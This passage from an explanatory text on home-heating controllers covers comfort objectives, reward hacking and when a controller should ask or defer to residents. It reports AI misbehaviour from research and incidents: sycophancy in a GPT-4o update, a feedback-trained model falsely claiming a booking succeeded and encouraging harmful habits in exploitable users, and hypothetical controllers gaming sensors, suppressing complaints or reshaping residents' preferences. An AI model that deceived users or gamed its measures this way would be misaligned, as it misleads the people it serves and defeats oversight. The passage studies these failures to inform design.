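A designer can at least treat a missing discomfort report as missing instead of recording it as zero discomfort. Giving the rare reports a large weight helps less because it also magnifies their errors, and one report filed in a bad mood could then change the heating for weeks. A temperature-based proxy such as Kelvin-hours is available as often as the meter reading, which is a practical reason to keep using it even though it measures something other than comfort. The designer can then use the reports to correct the comfort band.

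### Goals with a set point

Comfort is a set-point objective, which means that a quantity such as temperature should stay near a certain level, and both too much and too little count as failures. A smaller bill, by contrast, is always better if conditions stay the same. A controller rewarded for every degree of warmth would keep heating even after the residents had opened the windows. The comfort band prevents this by penalising temperatures above or below it.

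With several set points, a surplus in one place cannot make up for a shortage in another. Suppose the acceptable range is 20 to 24 °C, the living room is at 25 °C and the bedroom is at 17 °C. The average temperature is 21 °C, which is within the range even though both rooms are outside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) avoids this error by comparing each zone with its own limits before averaging. In this example, the violations are 1 °C and 3 °C, so the average violation is 2 °C.

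The shape of the penalty determines which room the controller adjusts first. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, a degree of improvement counts the same in either room, so the controller improves whichever room is cheaper to correct. With a squared penalty, warming the bedroom from three degrees too cold to two lowers the total by 5, while bringing the living room one degree back into its range lowers it by 1. Squaring therefore directs effort to the need furthest from being met, which is usually sensible when needs cannot replace one another.

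Money can be a set-point objective too. A household with €90 a month for heating may care a great deal about not exceeding that amount and very little about whether the bill is €70 or €75. A controller that keeps cutting the bill below €90 would then make the residents colder for a saving they hardly value.

### Several residents

Averaging across zones can hide one person's discomfort. In a house with six zones, a bedroom that is three degrees too cold adds only half a degree to the average violation. This matters more if someone is sleeping in the bedroom than if it is a spare room.

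A designer can treat each resident's comfort as a separate objective, but still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose plan D exposes the person downstairs to no cold and the person upstairs to 4 kelvin-hours of it, while plan E exposes each of them to 2.5. A controller that minimises the average chooses D, which averages 2 kelvin-hours per person, while one that protects the worst-off resident chooses E.

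Protecting the worst-off resident can give one person control of the house. If somebody is uncomfortable below 26 °C, the controller will keep heating for that person, however warm and expensive the house becomes for everybody else. Maximizing the average has the opposite fault, because small gains for several people can outweigh a serious loss for one. Hayes and colleagues note that fair outcomes for several people may be difficult or impossible to express in a single reward.

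The controller could also alternate between plan D and its mirror image. Each resident would then average 2 Kelvin-hours, which is better for both than the 2.5 under plan E, but one of them would still have 4 Kelvin-hours every evening. The mixture of plans A and C was a bad choice for a household that hated the fourth Kelvin-hour, but two residents who care mainly about equal treatment could reasonably accept alternating. The choice between SER and ESR therefore depends partly on what the residents consider fair.

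All of these rules assume that different people's discomfort can be compared. Suppose two residents rate their evenings from 1 to 5. One uses the whole scale, and the other gives only 4s and 5s. If the program uses the raw scores, the second person's worst evening counts as one point below the best score, and the first person's counts as four below. If it stretches each person's scores to fill the scale, a mild complaint from the second counts as much as misery from the first. No instrument can show which treatment is right. Kelvin-hours avoid the rating scale but assume that a degree outside the band is equally bad for everybody. A resident who understands the system could also get more heat by asking for a narrower band.

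When comfort is converted into money, its weight can depend on whether the person setting it pays the bill. Suppose two people share a living room, and each would pay 30 cents to avoid a Kelvin-hour of cold. Plan A becomes better than plan C at a weight of 50 cents per Kelvin-hour. If the person who pays the bill counts only their own comfort, they set the weight at 30 cents and the controller chooses C. But both people feel the cold, and together they would pay 60 cents to avoid it, so A is better for the household. A lodger whose rent includes heating has an incentive to set the weight too high, and could choose €5. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a controller that adds up amounts of money will favour the wealthier resident.

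Mu and colleagues suggest treating disagreements between people as different weights on the same objectives. One controller can then learn policies for everyone in the house and switch to a resident's own policy when that person is home alone. When two residents are in the same room, someone still has to choose the weights.

### Whether one number is enough

These failures are part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward can represent every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues discuss, holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one scalar (single-number) reward. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

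Everyone in this dispute can accept that people have several objectives. Roijers and colleagues explain that the hypothesis implies a designer can always convert these objectives into one. The designer would choose a formula that combines the totals for each objective, then find step-by-step rewards that add up to the same result. A critic can object that people cannot supply the formula, or that such rewards do not exist.

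Scalar rewards can represent the household that hates a fourth Kelvin-hour of cold, provided the policy can observe how much cold has accumulated that evening. The program can charge 10 cents for each of the first 3 Kelvin-hours and €2 for each one after that, and the charges add up to the right total burden. This supports the case for scalar rewards, but it makes the learning problem larger.

The conversion fails if the household wants the best average evening. If a designer gives evenings of plan A and plan C fixed scores, the average score of a mixture lies between the two, so a mixture can never beat both. Under SER, the mixture did beat both, with a burden of €1.80 against €3.00 and €3.30, so no reward for single evenings can represent that preference. A defender of the hypothesis could treat the whole winter as one task, keep a running total of cost and cold, and give the reward in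 spring. That works in theory, but a program that receives one reward a year would learn very slowly.

The two sides also agree on more than the papers' titles suggest. Roijers and colleagues assume that before a policy runs, somebody reduces its several totals to a single judgement, even if only in their head. A heat pump can run at only one power at a time, so a controller must somehow rank its options. The critics can reasonably ask that the designer not make this judgement alone before training, and not discard the separate totals afterwards. Even a controller trained on one number can log euros, Kelvin-hours and each resident's ratings separately, so the household can check what it gave up for a lower bill.

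## What happens when a satisfaction signal is optimised

A log of Kelvin-hours, overrides and ratings is useful only while those numbers track how content the residents are. The numbers may do so under an ordinary thermostat but stop once a program searches for ways to improve them. Researchers often call this Goodhart's law, or reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Some of the damage comes from random prediction error alone, without any loophole.

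### Picking the plan that looks best

Suppose a controller predicts how residents would rate each heating plan from 1 to 5. Residents would actually rate every plan 3.5, but the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The controller chooses the plan with the highest predicted rating, so it usually picks one with a large positive error.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan | Its average predicted rating |
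|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3.78 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 4.27 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 4.75 |

The predictor is right on average for randomly chosen plans, so testing it on such plans would reveal no problem. But if the plan it rates highest costs €1 more than the others, the household pays that extra €1 for no real improvement.

Choosing by a noisy prediction can still help when the plans differ. If their true ratings vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 plans appears 3.55σ better than average but is really 1.77σ better, so residents get half the predicted improvement. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, which reduces the overrating. A correlation of 0.75 between errors halves it. But a predictor will probably make its largest errors in conditions that are rare in its data, so a wide search may favour unusual plans.

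### When a proxy can be hacked

Better data reduces random error, but a proxy can also rank plans wrongly because of what it measures. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but a set of clean rooms with a higher reward is never worse for the owner than one with a lower reward. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

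Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also be harmless. A reward of 1 per room works if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner. The same reward fails if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth only 2.5 points to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

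J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from π′ to π then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their main theorem applies when the policies include all those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities. A proxy that ranks some policies above others is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if the true reward is the same for all of them. Even the robot's harmless reward for the attic and bedroom fails this test. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

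The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only those that hardly ever act at random, but it does not hold for a finite list of policies. For a controller that chooses among 20 fixed heating schedules, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from true satisfaction. But checking that a given proxy is unhackable requires knowing how the residents would rank the schedules.

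One misranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training program would find that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability does not guarantee hacking. They cite other researchers' experiments, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is therefore a reason to stop looking for a perfect comfort score, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm an imperfect one will do.

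*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to a resident's concerns. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary policy, and counts an optimised policy as hacking if it achieves less true reward than the ordinary one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. In a home, the ordinary policy could be the old thermostat, so a controller would be hacking its comfort score if residents were less content with it than with the thermostat, however high the score.

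### What the score leaves out

Incomplete scores are a common source of misranking. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose score covers only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends online content, with four attributes whose squares can total at most 100.

The same arithmetic can describe a house whose residents value low bills, warmth, fresh air and quiet equally. The best result is 5 units of each, for a total of 20. A controller that scores only low bills and warmth would provide 7.1 units of each and let fresh air and quiet fall to zero, perhaps by closing the vents and running a noisy heat pump at night. Its score would rise from 10 to 14.1, while the residents' total would fall from 20 to 14.1.

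Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually lowers the person's wellbeing below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further gain brings less benefit or takes more to achieve. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition makes the result less alarming for a house, because there is a limit to how loud a heat pump can get. If fresh air and quiet cannot fall below 4 units in the example, the residents' total is 19.7, almost the best possible.

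One remedy is therefore to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. A carbon dioxide sensor and a noise limit would do this for air and quiet, but a designer can only protect attributes that someone has thought of. Another remedy is for the person to revise the score often, so that it always covers what they currently care about most. In the model, this works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. Without the assumption about waste, the safest choice is to switch the robot off at once. Under further assumptions about the shape of benefits and costs, combining both remedies can lead to the best possible state. But the person must know what matters to them at each revision, and residents may not connect a week of headaches with the ventilation.

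### Sensors, reports and expectations in a home

A home controller could improve a satisfaction score without making anybody more content in at least three ways.

| Route | What the controller would do | Related evidence from homes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the sensor | Warm the thermostat and leave the room cold | In the Indiana trial, the thermostat's sensor often stopped the heating before the house reached the planned temperature |
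| Exploit the reporter | Make complaining tedious or impossible | Xcel's lockout in Colorado prevented overrides |
| Change the resident | Lower the temperature until expectations follow | Central heating helped to make steady warmth seem normal |

These cases document weaknesses that a controller could exploit, but in none of them did a program discover the weakness by optimising a score.

Whether a learned controller could warm the thermostat without warming the rest of the house depends on what it controls. A program that sets only the power of a single heat pump has little chance of doing this, but one that also controls a motorised valve on every radiator could. Suppose the thermostat is in the hall, and keeping the hall at 21 °C takes 0.3 kilowatts while heating the whole house takes 3. By opening only the hall valve, the controller would record zero kelvin-hours for a tenth of the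 energy, without interfering with the electronics.

A program can exploit residents' reports only if it has some control over how they report. A program that chooses when to send a survey could learn to wait until the room is warm. One that sets how long an override lasts could learn to shorten overrides until residents give up on them. A program that writes its own explanations might win approval without changing the heating, as happened with the simulated residents in EnergyBridge.

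Residents can also adapt their requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on tests of language models, points out that a model can score better by leading users to ask for things it already does well. Similarly, a resident who has learned that asking for 23 °C achieves nothing may start asking for 20 °C. The controller then meets a larger share of requests, although the heating has not improved.

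### Systems trained on approval

Chatbots provide stronger evidence that training can exploit approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a term to a weighted sum can reduce the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same.

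In OpenAI's usual tests, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company began a full rollback the next day.

The case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

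In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give a bad rating when told about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. A heating app that reported "your home is warming up" when the heat pump had failed would likewise be exploiting what residents cannot observe.

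In another task, users asked for support in harmful habits, but only some rewarded the model for giving it. Even when these made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating would hide this. A home controller with many customers could similarly learn which households tolerate cold without complaining, and save money by heating them less.

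Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, so the experiments do not establish how often real people give such ratings. They do show that a safety-trained model can learn to exploit them within a few rounds of ordinary training. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

Newer evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much training on preferences contributes to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented model families. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after it, most of it acquired from ordinary text and example answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*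 (2026) instead finds that when a learned reward favours agreement, this bias predicts how the model's behaviour changes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes conflicting earlier results.

These findings can be reconciled if the amount of flattery a preference stage adds depends on how strongly its data reward it. The models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from prepared comparisons, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from its own users. A home controller may already be biased before residents' ratings enter training. For example, a controller that copies old thermostat schedules could start by underheating homes whose residents had been saving money.

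Optimising behavioural signals does not always make a service worse. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live test of an assistant with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned rose by 2 to 3 percentage points while active minutes did not change, which is consistent with a better service. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight new versions of Meta's social chatbots increased engagement. However, engagement was the target, so the increases do not establish that users were more satisfied. The developers considered user reactions too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on trained annotators.

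### When the controller changes the resident

A controller can flatter a person into giving a better report, but it might also change the person so that their honest report improves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward function that the system's actions can change. The designer must then decide whether to use the person's judgement at the start, at each moment or at the end.

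Suppose a resident likes 22 °C in October. If the controller holds the house at 20 °C, the first month saves €15 but causes discomfort that the resident would pay €30 to avoid. After that month the resident is used to 20 °C, and each further month saves €15 with no discomfort. A controller that adds up savings minus discomfort, as the resident judges it at the time, would count a €15 loss over one month but a €60 gain over a six-month winter. If it planned far enough ahead, it would therefore hold the house at 20 °C and change the temperature the resident prefers.

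Judging the whole winter by the resident's October taste removes this incentive, because every month at 20 °C then counts as a loss of €15. But if the resident later came to prefer 20 °C for their own reasons, the controller would keep heating to suit their old taste, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Judging the whole winter by the March taste is worse, because the uncomfortable first month would not count at all.

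Most of the controllers described earlier don't plan far enough ahead to pursue such a change deliberately. MPC usually plans hours ahead, and with the discount factor in the Brussels study, a reward one month away has almost no weight. Carroll and colleagues warn that short horizons bring other problems, because a system may ignore later harms, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait. A company can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. If its engineers keep whichever version of the controller received the fewest complaints each winter, they may select one that lowers expectations, even though no version planned to.

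Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most protective one allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every taste the person might come to have. In the example, the cooler house is worse by the resident's October taste, so the controller must leave the thermostat alone. That would protect a resident who never noticed the change, but it would also prevent the controller from helping one who dislikes 20 °C now and wants to get used to it. These two residents could have identical temperature logs, so no formula based on temperature alone can separate welcome from unwelcome influence.

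### Why a limit does not cure a faulty proxy

A designer could require the controller to keep satisfaction above a limit instead of maximising it. This removes some of the pressure to raise the rating. If the predicted rating only has to stay above 4, raising it to 5 does nothing for the controller's objective, and neither does flattering residents who are already content.

But the controller still minimises cost, and the cheapest plan that passes may pass only because of a prediction error. Suppose there are 100 cheap plans that residents would rate 3, and the predictor's errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each plan has a 2.3 per cent chance of being predicted to rate 4 or more, so there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one passes. The controller will choose it over any more expensive plan that residents would actually rate 4. Raising the limit to 4.5 reduces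 the chance of this to about 13 per cent, but it also rejects many plans that are good enough, so the household pays more.

A biased sensor causes the same problem even without random error. In a house that the controller keeps near the lower temperature limit, like the Swiss one, a thermometer that reads half a degree too high will leave the room half a degree below the limit for much of the winter.

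The shadow price of the limit determines how much a controller can save by exploiting it. At 10 cents per Kelvin-hour, a sensor that reads one degree too warm for ten hours saves about €1. On a mild day, when the house stays inside the band without heating, the same error saves nothing. Exploitation is most profitable when the weather is cold and energy is expensive, which is also when residents most need the limit to work. A controller could also meet a limit on complaints by making them harder to file.

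### Partial remedies

A held-out survey, which the controller never uses for training or for choosing a plan, can reveal that ratings have fallen while the controller's own score has risen. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar role, and their doubts were a better guide than the ratings. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that questionnaire results improved after a recommender was trained on satisfaction questionnaires. Because the questionnaires were also used for training, this is weaker evidence than a held-out survey would provide, although viewing time and other measures improved too.

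A survey is no longer a held-out test once people repeatedly use it to choose between controllers. If individual votes have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the average of 30 votes has a standard error of about 0.2. A company that surveys ten equally good versions, with 30 votes each, and keeps the highest-rated one will overrate it by about 0.3 points on average. A new survey of the chosen version corrects this overestimate, but no survey corrects for residents whose expectations have fallen, because they can honestly report being content.

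Weaker optimisation means searching less hard for the highest score. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, programs that choose at random among high-scoring options, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists other proposals to limit optimisation. If 100 plans are equally good, choosing at random from the ten with the highest scores, instead of always taking the top one, reduces the average overrating by 31 per cent, from 2.51σ to 1.73σ. If the plans really differ, the true benefit of choosing falls by the same percentage. Weaker optimisation is most worthwhile when a proxy works well up to a point and then fails badly, as it does in some of the experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite. Even then it may not be enough, because Williams and colleagues' model learned harmful behaviour after very little training.

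Combining several independent signals is an easier way to reduce random error. Averaging four equally accurate predictors with unrelated errors halves the overrating of the highest-scoring of 100 plans, from 2.51σ to 1.25σ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overrating falls only to 1.98σ. Overrides, ratings and complaints are less independent than they look, because all three depend on the same person being willing to report. A bedroom thermometer complements the ratings better than overrides or complaints do, because it fails for different reasons.

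Filtering out suspicious training data is less dependable. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but still steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests a simpler precaution: limiting the policies available to the controller. It cannot learn to shorten overrides or time surveys to get better ratings if a separate program, not optimised for the score, sets the override length and survey times. This uses almost no extra energy. The controller could still heat only the hall, so a house with a valve on every radiator also needs a thermometer in every room where people spend their time.

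## When to ask, defer or hold back

Restricting what a controller can do limits the damage from a faulty comfort score, but the controller must still act when it has no reliable measure of what the residents want. It can ask them, defer by proposing a plan for a resident to approve or refuse, or hold back and keep to the household's usual routine.

### What an answer is worth

In the earlier example, plan A costs €3.00 and leaves no cold, plan B costs €2.20 and leaves 3 Kelvin-hours of cold, and plan C costs €1.00 and leaves 4. Suppose nobody has entered the household's weight w, and the controller treats €0.10 and €1.50 per Kelvin-hour as equally likely.

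| Plan | Score at w = 0.10 | Score at w = 1.50 | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| B | 2.50 | 6.70 | 4.60 | 3.70 |
| C | 1.40 | 7.00 | 4.20 | 4.00 |

If the controller doesn't ask, its best choice is A, with an average score of €3.00. If it learned w first, it would choose C at the low weight and A at the high one, for an average of (1.40 + 3.00) / 2 = €2.20. Learning w therefore lowers the average score by 80 cents, so the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the residents is valued at less than that.

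An answer has value only if it could change the plan. If the two possible weights were €0.80 and €2.00, A would be best at both, so asking would achieve nothing. The value is highest when the controller is close to switching plans. In the original example, the answer is worth 8 cents if the low weight has a probability of 5 per cent, 20 cents at 95 per cent, and €1.14 at about 71 per cent, where A and C have the same expected score.

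Residents also make mistakes, perhaps because they are imagining a cold living room from a warm office. If their answers are right 80 per cent of the time, C has an expected score of €2.52 after the answer "low", only 48 cents better than A. The controller hears that answer half the time, so the question is worth 24 cents instead of 80. If answers are right less than 71 per cent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because A remains the better choice whatever the resident says.

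One answer can be used for many evenings. If w stays the same and similar plans are available each evening, a single correct answer saves an average of €24 over 30 evenings. This favours asking one careful question at the start of winter over asking a quick one every day, and asking again when something changes, such as a baby arriving.

When nobody can answer, the controller can use the last column of the table, which shows each plan's largest regret. Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available at the same weight. Plan A's largest regret is €1.60, which occurs when the household pays for warmth it hardly values. The largest regrets for B and C are higher, so a controller designed to minimize its largest regret also chooses A.

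The regret calculation needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which weights the designer lists. If the higher weight were €0.80 instead of €1.50, C would have the smallest maximum regret, at €1.20. A designer who adds a very high weight as a precaution can therefore make the controller heat every home fully.

### Letting the resident decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse deferring as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The human knows the action's value, U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the robot's next best option, deferring then gains

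Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

The first term is the benefit over doing nothing, and the second is the harm avoided by not acting at once. In the house, suppose the action is switching from plan A to plan C. The switch gains €1.60 at the low weight and loses €4.00 at the high one, so the two terms are €0.80 and €2.00. Deferring gains €0.80, the same as the value of asking.

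This result holds only if the robot treats the human's decision as information about U. If the robot models the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, deferring is never better than the better of the other two options. A home controller that models overrides as random disturbances would likewise have no incentive to wait for one.

The incentive also disappears when the robot's model is certain of U and allows for human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent an error-prone human with the formula

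P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. At a β of €1, a resident allows plan C 83 per cent of the time when it is good for them and 2 per cent of the time when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 63 cents. At a β of €5, the figures are 58 and 31 per cent, and deferring is 16 cents worse than simply keeping plan A. The paper's own example of a human who should not decide is a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car.

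Now suppose the controller's model puts all the probability on a weight of €0.10. At a β of €1, the model predicts that the resident will wrongly refuse plan C 17 per cent of the time, so asking appears to cost €0.27. The controller therefore acts without asking, and the household loses €4.00 if the true weight is €1.50.

A designer should therefore be careful about letting the program estimate how error-prone a resident is. A resident who keeps refusing plan C may be careless, or may have a higher w than the model allows. If the program attributes every refusal to carelessness, it will stop consulting the person who could correct it. This is a good reason to preserve the resident's right to refuse even when the program calculates that asking is not worthwhile.

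### Assistance games

In a more general version, both sides act repeatedly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameters θ that determine it. Both know the prior probability of each θ, and each observes the other's actions. Researchers now often call this an assistance game. In the heating example, θ is the weight w.

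Because both players gain when the robot learns what the human values, teaching and asking can be good strategies without any special reward for them. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a strong preference would make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. She could instead make one of each, giving up 0.04 on her own two items to show the robot that she values both kinds about equally. If the robot interprets her choice that way, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

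A resident might set the thermostat to 25 °C for an hour to show that the room has been too cold all week, without wanting 25 °C. A controller that assumes every action is the resident's best choice in isolation would miss that signal.

These games are difficult to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also works without assuming that the human is rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human's best strategy included teaching, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

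*AssistanceZero* (2025) tests this approach on a much larger problem, a building task similar to the game Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals. This suggests that a large number of possible preferences need not rule out the approach in a home. But the game draws each goal from a known distribution, so researchers can check an assistant's work against the true goal. A home has no record of its residents' true preferences to check against.

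### A stated weight as evidence

Even a weight that somebody has typed into the controller can leave w uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the true reward the robot would earn in the training situations by following the stated reward. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, so a larger β means fewer mistakes. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated reward how likely each possible true reward is. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, the stated reward gives no reason to favour either.

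Suppose an engineer tries w = €1 on evenings like the one in the example and is satisfied when the controller chooses plan A. Any weight above €0.50 would have produced the same plan, so the choice of €1 is evidence that w is above €0.50, but of little else.

If electricity becomes ten times as expensive, a controller that takes a weight of €1 literally will choose plan C at €10 over plan A at €30. But A is better for a household whose w is above €5, and the engineer's choice on those earlier evenings doesn't rule out a w that high, so the controller has a good reason to ask.

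The researchers tested the method on small maps of grass, dirt and a target, using a reward that took no account of lava. Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps but was absent from the training map. A robot that followed the stated reward literally could walk through it. A second robot sampled many rewards consistent with training and chose the route with the best result under the worst of them. It reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions of the task. Both robots did worse when a separate program first had to classify the terrain.

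A controller that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. On the expensive evening, a controller that allowed for weights up to €10 would spend €30 on plan A, because plan C could be as bad as spending €50. This would be a poor choice for a household that would much rather wear a jumper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

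Their tests also help to define holding back. A cautious planner needs a reference behaviour against which to judge risk. One option is the robot's starting position, which encourages it to stay where it is when the rewards are uncertain, but the average behaviour in training worked better. In a home, the equivalent of that average is the usual heating routine. A controller that used its starting state instead might leave the heat pump off all night in January because it was off at 18:00, and let the house get cold.

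### When the model leaves out the resident's real preference

All these methods can fail if they don't allow for the household's true preference. The earlier household, for example, hardly minds 3 Kelvin-hours of cold but hates the fourth, so it prefers B to A and A to C. A controller that assumes w is constant might ask the household to choose between A and C. The household truthfully chooses A, and the controller infers a high w and never offers B, which would be 50 cents better every evening. Asking the same question again would only increase the controller's confidence in the wrong model.

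Offering all three plans would reveal the problem, because no constant weight is consistent with choosing B. A designer can also assign some probability to preferences outside the model, and have the controller return to the usual routine when the answers do not fit the model. Neither precaution helps if the missing preference concerns something left out of every plan, such as the noise of the heat pump.

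The assumption about errors can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and does not represent systematic mistakes. An engineer who always forgets about noise will forget it in every test home, so matching results from 20 homes do not provide 20 independent pieces of evidence.

### Consent before the plan runs

In EnergyBridge, a simulated test by Wu and colleagues, the controller acts only with the household's consent. A company that pools the flexible electricity use of many homes asks a household to use less between 18:00 and 19:00. A language-model agent estimates the possible reduction, uses conventional control programs to prepare a plan, and explains the plan to the household. Each simulated resident accepts, refuses or asks for changes. If the household refuses, its ordinary routine continues.

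The main test covered five households in simulated homes in Tianjin and Berlin, with one event a day for seven days. It compared the EnergyBridge agent with HEMA, an earlier language-model assistant, and with three conventional controllers, in 350 runs. EnergyBridge had the highest acceptance rate, 40.0 percentage points above HEMA's in Tianjin and 42.9 points above it in Berlin. During the events, homes with EnergyBridge also used 35.2 per cent less electricity than those with HEMA in Tianjin and 23.4 per cent less in Berlin.

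Some of that saving probably comes from the consent rule, because a method whose plans households often refuse will return to the ordinary routine more often, however well it controls the appliances. In a separate simulation, the ordinary routine used about 5.5 kilowatt-hours in the event hour, compared with 1.6 for EnergyBridge.

Wu and colleagues also tested, over 70 later events per method, whether each home delivered the reduction that the program had promised. They counted a promise as accurate if the actual reduction was between 80 and 120 per cent of the promised amount.

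| Method | Plans accepted | Promises accurate, among accepted plans | Accepted and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyBridge | 71.4% | 90.0% | 64.3% |
| HEMA | 37.1% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| MPC | 27.1% | 63.2% | 17.1% |
| RL | 24.3% | 70.6% | 17.1% |
| Rules and scheduling | 22.9% | 93.8% | 21.4% |

The rule-based scheduler predicted reductions most accurately, but households refused more than three quarters of its plans. A grid company can't use a reduction that residents refuse, so it has its own reason to care about consent.

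The test can count a household as consenting even when one member would refuse. The program averages the members' probabilities of accepting, then uses a random draw to decide for the whole household. If four members would each accept with a probability of 90 per cent and the fifth would certainly refuse, the plan has a 72 per cent chance of going ahead, even though the fifth may be the one who is at home during the event.

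Wu and colleagues checked the simulation against the judgements of 584 people aged 20 to 55, who each played one of six roles, such as caregiver or electric-car commuter. Each person judged three plans for an event in Tianjin without seeing which method had produced each plan. They accepted 72.1 per cent of EnergyBridge's plans, 45.2 per cent of HEMA's and 25.7 per cent of MPC's. The language model ranked the methods in the same order, and its acceptance rates differed from the human ones by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

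EnergyBridge led HEMA in all six roles, with the smallest lead for price-sensitive residents (15.5 points) and the largest for caregivers (37.4 points). These results support the simulation as a guide to how groups of role-players will answer, but do not establish that it can predict one resident's decision.

### What acceptance measures

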